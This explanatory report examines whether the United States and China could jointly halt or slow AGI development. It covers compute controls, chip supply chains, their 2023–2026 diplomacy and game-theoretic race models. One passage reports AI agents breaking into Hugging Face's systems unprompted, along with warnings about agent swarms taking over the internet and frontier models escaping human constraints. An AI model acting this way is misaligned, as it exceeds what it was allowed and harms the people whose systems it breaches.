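# Could the United States and China jointly limit AGI? Incentives, enforcement and surveillance

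## What would it mean for the United States and China to limit AGI together?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. A single system could do the jobs of both a tax lawyer and a chip engineer. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. It could, for example, run a research programme that no human laboratory could keep up with. Many AI companies say they intend to build such systems, and some researchers want governments to slow or stop them by international agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such an agreement.

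One of the eight, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence most, because they expect people to lose control of it permanently. They would still stop development short of AGI, since an AGI that can do AI research might lead to a superintelligence within months or a few years. They add that people who don't share this fear could want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or war.

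### Compute, training and weights

The proposals largely work by controlling compute, which means the computing power used to train or run AI and the chips that supply it. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 2.5 times 1.3. Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros) for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025.

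AI chips are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100. It came out in 2022 at about $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. An H100's theoretical maximum is roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that rate, one H100 would need about 127 years to train DeepSeek-R1, and 10,000 would need less than five days. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a unit that lets people add up different kinds of chips. For instance, Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which Epoch AI counts as 880,000 H100-equivalents because most are weaker than an H100.

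Training creates a model. Chips process a vast amount of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until its output is good. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, as scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

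Algorithmic progress means better methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Two years later, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's general capability index (about 137 against 126), using roughly a sixth of the training compute.

### Three different aims

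Limiting AGI together can mean quite different things, and an agreement between the United States and China could achieve one but fail at another.

Limiting AGI together may mean mutual restraint, where each country stops or caps its own development. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, both governments would ban training runs above a fixed size within their borders, but people could keep using existing AI.

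They may instead mean non-proliferation, keeping AGI out of the hands of other states and private groups. The two powers could want this without restraining themselves. They could keep building while jointly controlling chip sales to everyone else, which would amount to a duopoly. Restraint without non-proliferation looks short-lived. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with nobody enforcing it on the rest of the world, would last a couple of years. The first estimate fits the measured gap between the two countries' models fairly well, but the second is much less certain. Non-proliferation would also require both governments to control what their own companies publish, because the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months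 between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's index.

The remaining possibility is a shared speed limit, under which both countries keep advancing but no faster than they agree is safe. The fullest version is Plan A, the US–China agreement in a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), quotes an episode from the scenario set in 2031. In the episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue until Xi Jinping agrees to ban it if the United States does too.

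The essay objects that this is no procedure at all, because Plan A covers at length how each side could see and even destroy the other's compute but says almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness plus case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation. The objection has some force against any speed limit, because the parties would need to make a new decision each time somebody invents something, whereas a halt needs only one rule that they revise now and then.

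Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government needs largely the same equipment to slow or steer AI development as to halt it, because in each case it has to know how AI chips are being used. Barnett also thinks that almost any lasting restraint requires each country to check on its rivals, since a country that slows down alone risks falling behind.

### Why these two countries

The United States and China have few serious competitors in frontier AI. They account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind frontier models, the most capable models of their day, according to a chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch AI's database of notable models, updated in August 2026.

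The United States has far more AI compute than China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted about 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of all AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's total is hard to pin down because so much of it was smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

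How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends a good deal on the test, but the gap measured in time has been fairly steady. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four or more than 14. In May 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

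Other reports from the same year describe near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gave a gap of 2.7%, based on Stanford's index. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

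Some of CAISI's own results suggest that comparisons can disagree because the two countries score about the same on exams, while the United States leads on long practical tasks. On a multiple-choice science exam, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9%. On an unpublished test in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar gap on a simulated attack on a company network, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models.

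By December 2026, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth before the index's makers changed its tests in late October. They had added real software engineering and more unpublished questions, and Qi suspects that the new tests exposed a weakness the old ones had missed. Given CAISI's results, that seems likely, and six to eight months is probably the best single estimate of how far Chinese models lagged on demanding work in 2026, with some chance that the gap has since grown.

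It also makes political sense to start with the United States and China, because no other pair of countries could plausibly try to bring in nearly every other state. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition including both could do this, through influence and shared benefits where those are enough and through sanctions where they aren't.

### How an AI chip comes into being

Nvidia is the best-known designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. All of them except Huawei send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon, with features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines.

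This step yields the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, sits beside the die and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory. TSMC then joins the die and memory in one package. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how the packaged chips then go into servers, and the servers into data-centre racks.

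Some of these steps are much more specific to AI than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. A cap on high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would therefore affect AI almost exclusively, while a cap on advanced logic dies would also affect phones and many other products.

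China has a separate, weaker supply chain for AI chips. Huawei designs the chips, the Shanghai company SMIC fabricates them, and CXMT has begun to make high-bandwidth memory. American export controls restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and SMIC's best process in mass production packs transistors about half as densely as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million), and much of that depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

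This supply chain is small, but it has already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That matters for a joint limit because the United States and its allies could cut off the main supply chain without Beijing's consent, but they would need that consent to inspect SMIC's factories.

### Why proposals regulate chips, and training before inference

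AI chips are physical objects, so people can count them. Epoch AI put the world total at about 20.2 million, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that it could trace 15.7 million of those to the company that owned them. Five American cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Each chip costs about as much as a car and draws around 1,000 watts, so a large collection is hard to mistake for anything else.

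Algorithms and weights have none of these properties. A better training method can spread through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett concludes that a country that trained a dangerous model and then deleted every copy might have no way to prove that none survived.

Counting chips has its own problems. About 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips had no clearly traced owner, and Barnett thinks tracking new chips from the factory is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Chips are also only a proxy for capability, which is what the parties really care about. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous result, and algorithmic progress keeps lowering that threshold, so they would restrict some research as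 well as hardware.

Most of these schemes target training first because of its scale. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and then only a few to run. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fill a data centre, while a few fit in a cupboard. A government that wants to prevent a model from being trained therefore has to watch a small number of very large sites, but once the weights have spread, it would have to watch every site with a handful of chips to stop people from using the model.

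Those numbers slightly overstate the contrast. A few chips can run one copy of a model, but serving millions of users takes huge clusters. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem. This moves some of the danger from training to inference, though Barnett adds that doing it on a dangerous scale might also require large clusters that inspectors were already watching. A model good enough to do AI research would be harder to contain, because its owner could make rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, with no large training run to detect. Barnett therefore argues that an agreement should prevent the training of such models, since containing one afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters.

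## What have the two governments agreed, and what do they say they want?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to limit AGI, whether by a halt, a joint ban on its spread or a shared limit on the pace of development. They had agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and their leaders had made several statements about human control. None of this obliged either country to train a smaller model, publish less or let foreign inspectors count its chips.

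### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or on purpose, and resolved to cooperate in studying the risks. It was a political statement that imposed no limits, inspections or penalties.

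Later that month, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They exchanged views on technical risks and global governance. A planned second session never took place, and the talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

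In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this statement. If so, even one limited round of talks can help produce an agreement. The Lima statement is the most specific understanding about AI that both countries have put on record, but it covers only one decision, and either military may still use AI to detect missiles or advise the people who decide. Neither country's military can check what the other does.

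### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start talks between the governments. The ministry gave no agenda.

Some American accounts went further. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who speaks for the administration on AI talks with China, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported, without naming its source, that the two countries had agreed to set up shared guardrails for the most powerful models. But Trump claimed less. According to Fudan University, he told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

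Trump's account matches the Chinese one, so the presidents had probably agreed to talk about guardrails without settling on any. Bessent expected the talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen.

### Washington, September 2026

The first session was part of a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry confirming this on 24 September, while Xi was in Washington for a state visit. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

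Each government then published its own list of results. AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Under that item, the two countries would establish a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

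The American version is almost the same except for one term. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and saying that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. When a reporter asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry said it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, but it didn't say that China had adopted it. The English name is also misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue could cover only chatbots and fraud and never superintelligence proper.

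The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but its terms are vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government that lost control of a model could therefore keep quiet about it without breaking any published promise.

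### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It's unclear when the new dialogue will first meet or whether senior officials will attend. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about both on 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department in charge. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the coming presidential meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming.

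Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's summary of the trip mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly, but no agreed testing method, definition of an incident or other result seems to have become public by early December.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, which reports Xi saying the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and records no reply from Trump.

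Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that he had rejected worldwide rules. These positions are compatible, since two governments can make a deal without a global regulator, but they give little idea of what the guardrails would be.

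The next day Bessent described something much more definite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he counted an understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover an automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles, which has only seconds to react, while the second probably wouldn't. Requiring that humans be "involved" is also weaker than requiring that they be in control.

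No written statement from the meeting contains this understanding. Xi's line about human control is broad enough to include it, so Bessent may well have reported the conversation fairly. But China has not publicly confirmed a specific promise about military decisions, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is firmer because both governments put it in writing. Trump and Xi could put this understanding in writing too when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

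### American aims

The Trump administration's first stated aim is to stay ahead of China in AI. In May Bessent called keeping that lead "of utmost importance" and argued that China was willing to discuss guardrails because it was behind. He also spoke of building American practices and values into AI models and then spreading them to the world.

Trump has opposed slowing AI development even when American companies proposed it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would slow down too. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Trump played down the need for a slowdown and told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." At the White House summit later that month, he accepted the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve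 American leadership, The Straits Times reported in November. His talk of joint guardrails in Shenzhen therefore suggests that he has become somewhat more open to working with China, but not that he has become more open to slowing development.

The administration also rules out international control. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Most of the stronger proposals for limiting AGI need inspectors or some other standing institution, so this position is an obstacle to them, at least if Kratsios would count a body run by only two countries as global governance.

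The other American aim is to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors. This narrow kind of non-proliferation is the closest either government has come to proposing a joint limit. Fudan University points out that this aim suits diplomacy well, because the two sides can discuss a common enemy without discussing their own military competition.

A protocol to keep advanced AI from criminals would soon lead to an argument about open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which a terrorist group can get as easily as a university can. The protocol would achieve little if it exempted these models, but restricting them would mostly affect Chinese companies. Neither government's published list of results mentions open-weight models. Outside the talks, Bessent has called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual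 Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Kimi K3 came out. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards.

### Chips as a bargaining issue

The United States could offer to sell China more chips in return for restraint, or threaten to sell it fewer. So far, American chip policy has been separate from the AI talks.

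In December 2025 Trump announced that he would approve export licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended it by arguing that AI progress had reached a plateau, a claim that the events of 2026 have contradicted.

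Under rules from January 2026, the licences require that the US government get a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. If all of them had bought the maximum, China would have gained about 750,000 H100-equivalents, adding more than a third to the roughly two million it had.

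Hardly any of this happened. Nvidia had delivered no H200s under the licences by late May, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". Trump says this is because China wants to develop its own chips. Fudan University responds that this leaves out the American conditions, which raised fears of tampering and hidden back doors and would have meant accepting American authority over the supply chain. Both explanations are probably right. Chinese chips made up more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025, so buyers had an alternative, though a weaker one.

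If China will turn down several hundred thousand good chips to avoid depending on the United States, offering more chips on similar terms in a future bargain is unlikely to persuade it to accept much restraint. Newer chips or easier conditions might work better, but American politics makes both hard to offer. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell China technology that it could copy and use to get ahead.

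On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the meeting left unresolved. Neither government has publicly offered to trade chips for limits on AGI.

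### Chinese aims

China's officials talk more about safety than Trump does. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech to AI safety. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to be "always under human control". He used nearly the same phrase in Washington and Shenzhen. Keeping AI under human control is a safety aim that doesn't limit capability, so a government could hold to it while building AGI as fast as it can.

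China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, and that China was ready to keep talking with the United States as well. A central UN role is close to the opposite of what Kratsios wants, though it need not prevent a deal between the two countries alone. China has also launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some people in Washington see as a rival to American-led groupings.

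China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such laws could give Chinese regulators some of the powers that an international limit would need, but they wouldn't commit China to anything abroad.

The bluntest warning came the same month in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The party chooses what it prints in Qiushi carefully, so the essay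 is decent evidence that senior people in Beijing now take the danger seriously, or at least want others to discuss it, though it isn't a government decision.

### What Chinese scholars suggest

Scholars at Chinese universities have been more specific than their government, but they don't speak for it. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained in September that China had not publicly stated a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left the Americans to set most of it. She would begin the talks with misuse by non-state actors, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and then compare methods for testing models. For emergencies, she suggests that each country start by naming contact points in the relevant agencies. She worries most that one side's AI could malfunction and the other side could mistake the malfunction for an attack. She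 also advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but the US Commerce Department did not follow that advice in November.

Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the Lima statement. According to aisafetychina's summary, he proposes bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and working out detailed rules for AI in nuclear command, where he considers a complete ban unrealistic.

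Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incidents and testing if they go both ways. She thinks China would refuse to submit to reviews that the United States designed alone, and she doesn't want safety to become an excuse for restricting open-source models. Her position conflicts with the most obvious way of carrying out Bessent's protocol.

None of these three proposes capping training runs or stopping short of AGI, and Xiao has called a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic. Cai also insists that poorer countries must have a part in governing AI, which would count against the two countries governing it alone.

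## Would either country gain by agreeing?

The two governments have agreed to talk, but neither has offered to stop short of AGI. Each would have to expect to gain more from restraint than from trying to build AGI first.

### Reasons to hold back

The most discussed reason to agree is the risk of losing control of AI. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a superintelligence nobody controls threatens the country that built it as much as its rival,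 so neither country can escape this danger by winning the race.

A race to AGI could also start a war before either country wins the race. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack only because they are hard to find, so a country that expected its rival to find them might sabotage or bomb the rival's AI programme before that happened.

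A close race also makes misuse by terrorists and criminals harder to prevent, since companies hurrying to release models have less time to build safeguards.

The last motive is to prevent power from becoming concentrated at home. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) warns that an uncontrolled race could end in "permanent techno-oligarchy", even if humans keep control of the AI. A president or a ruling party has some reason to fear a company whose AI could do the work of the army and the civil service. But this is probably the weakest of the four motives, because a government's leaders may expect to hold the power themselves.

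### Reasons to race

The country that gets AGI first could gain a large military and economic advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, notes that China's military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It predicts that a government could deploy a new model's military capabilities within weeks. AI could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so the country that leads in AI could come to lead in other fields too.

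Each side also fears that the other will keep going. In late 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited this as proof that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone.

One company's roadmap isn't national policy, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. If that's right, an American sprint to beat China could cause China to start racing.

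### A worked example

Suppose each country values winning the race to AGI at 100, parity under an agreement at 60, losing at 10 and a catastrophe at 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race ends in catastrophe with probability p, even if only one country races.

If both countries hold back, each gets 60. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability p, so it can expect 100 × (1 − p) and its rival can expect 10 × (1 − p). If both race, each can expect 55 × (1 − p), because 55 is halfway between the 100 for winning and the 10 for losing.

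A country therefore gains by racing against a restrained rival if 100 × (1 − p) is more than 60, which means p is below 40%. The table shows one country's expected payoff when p is below and above 40%.

| Chance of catastrophe | This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hold back | 60 | 8 |
| 20% | Race | 80 | 44 |
| 60% | Hold back | 60 | 4 |
| 60% | Race | 40 | 22 |

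At 20%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and expect 44 each, although each would have had 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because a country that was certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

At 60%, a country has nothing to gain by racing against a restrained rival. But if it expects the rival to race, it should race too, since 22 is better than 4. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

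The trust needed to hold back varies a lot with the level of risk. At a 60% risk, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 47% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 83% at a 45% risk, just above the line, and falls to 18% at an 80% risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar model but adds the speed of detection. If the rival noticed the cheating at once and joined the race, the cheating country would be back to even odds. Cheating would then be worth at most 55, and the country wouldn't gain by it at any level of risk.

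### How much depends on the numbers

The 40% line depends on the payoffs chosen. If parity were worth 80, the line would fall to 20%. Scoring a catastrophe at 0 and defeat at 10 treats them as almost equally bad, which is strange if the catastrophe is human extinction. If a catastrophe is scored at −100 and the other original payoffs are unchanged, the line falls to 20%. At −300, it falls to 10%.

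Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. At that risk, the example is a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe is scored as 0 and an assurance game if it is scored as −300. Two governments that agree on the risk could therefore still disagree about which game they are in.

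The two governments may well not accept the same forecast. Suppose Washington puts p at 20% and Beijing puts it at 60%. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint but can see that Washington won't agree, so it races too. The more optimistic government decides the outcome for both. Such disagreement is likely, given how uncertain the experts are. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

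The example also assumes that each country acts as a single decision-maker and chooses once, between two options. Real governments can watch each other and change course, or keep developing while spending more on safety. An American president has to think about the next election. A country that loses the race might also go on to build its own AGI, which would create a second risk of catastrophe.

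### Formal models of AI races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race in 2016. In their model, each team can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other's progress, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

Roussel and colleagues build on that model by varying the gap between the two countries, the advantage of winning and how sure anyone can be that superintelligence is possible. They also allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning, which the earlier model did not.

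For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest with fairly predictable technology, the paper's formulas imply that both will race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above that ratio a mutual pause is stable, but the countries face the trust problem from the worked example until the ratio reaches about 8.9. Beyond that point both pause, because each should pause even if its rival races. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. Greater doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also favours a pause.

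Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, so a pause is becoming more plausible. They are probably right about the trend, but much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. That evidence shows little about what the current US government believes.

Other models assume that racing is very dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) both conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In the second paper's table, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each country, while racing against a restrained rival is worth 3. The conclusion follows from those payoffs, but a government that expects to win safely would assign different values.

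*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. Since a catastrophe hurts everyone equally, whoever causes it, the harm cancels out of each country's calculation. Greater harm therefore does nothing to deter the race, and it widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", where countries deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off for it. According to a Lowy Institute essay, Washington and Beijing are in this region now because both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

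The same cancellation happens in the right-hand column of the table above. Once the rival is racing, a higher p shrinks both of a country's payoffs by the same proportion, so racing stays better. This bleak result follows if each country assumes that somebody will build AGI, but not if both can hold back and each can see the other doing so.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors who continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed, instead of choosing only once. Safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable of the two AIs stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time, and it becomes more likely the further that AI gets ahead of safety research.

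Suppose that a joint sprint would raise both sides' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research can keep up with half that speed. Slowing to that pace would mean giving up about 5 percentage points of growth a year, so both sides would do better by pacing if sprinting carried a risk of disaster above roughly 5% a year. But this shared benefit doesn't guarantee that they will pace. If each side responds only to the current state of the race, racing is the only stable outcome at low risk, racing and pacing are both stable at middling risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk.

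That last case has no equivalent in the worked example. It arises because a competitor who pauses can count on the other to slow down eventually out of fear for its own survival. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because one competitor can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowledge of a rival's progress was dangerous, but in their model each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't use what it learns to respond to a breach. Two governments that keep watching each other are closer to the newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, who wrote it about companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

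### Which side needs a deal more?

The United States is ahead, so even odds overstate China's chances. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both raced, and p is 20%. The leader can then expect about 66 from a race and the laggard about 22. An agreement worth 60 to each would be much better than a race for the laggard but slightly worse for the leader. The leader would refuse it unless p were above about 27%.

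Roussel and colleagues find instead that the leader is more willing to pause. If the leader would win a fair contest 90% of the time, it pauses whatever the laggard does once a catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The laggard keeps racing until a catastrophe is about 3.7 times that bad. The results differ because the pause in their model leaves the leader in front, whereas the agreement in the worked example makes the two countries equal. The country that is behind has more reason to want a deal that closes the gap than one that freezes it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

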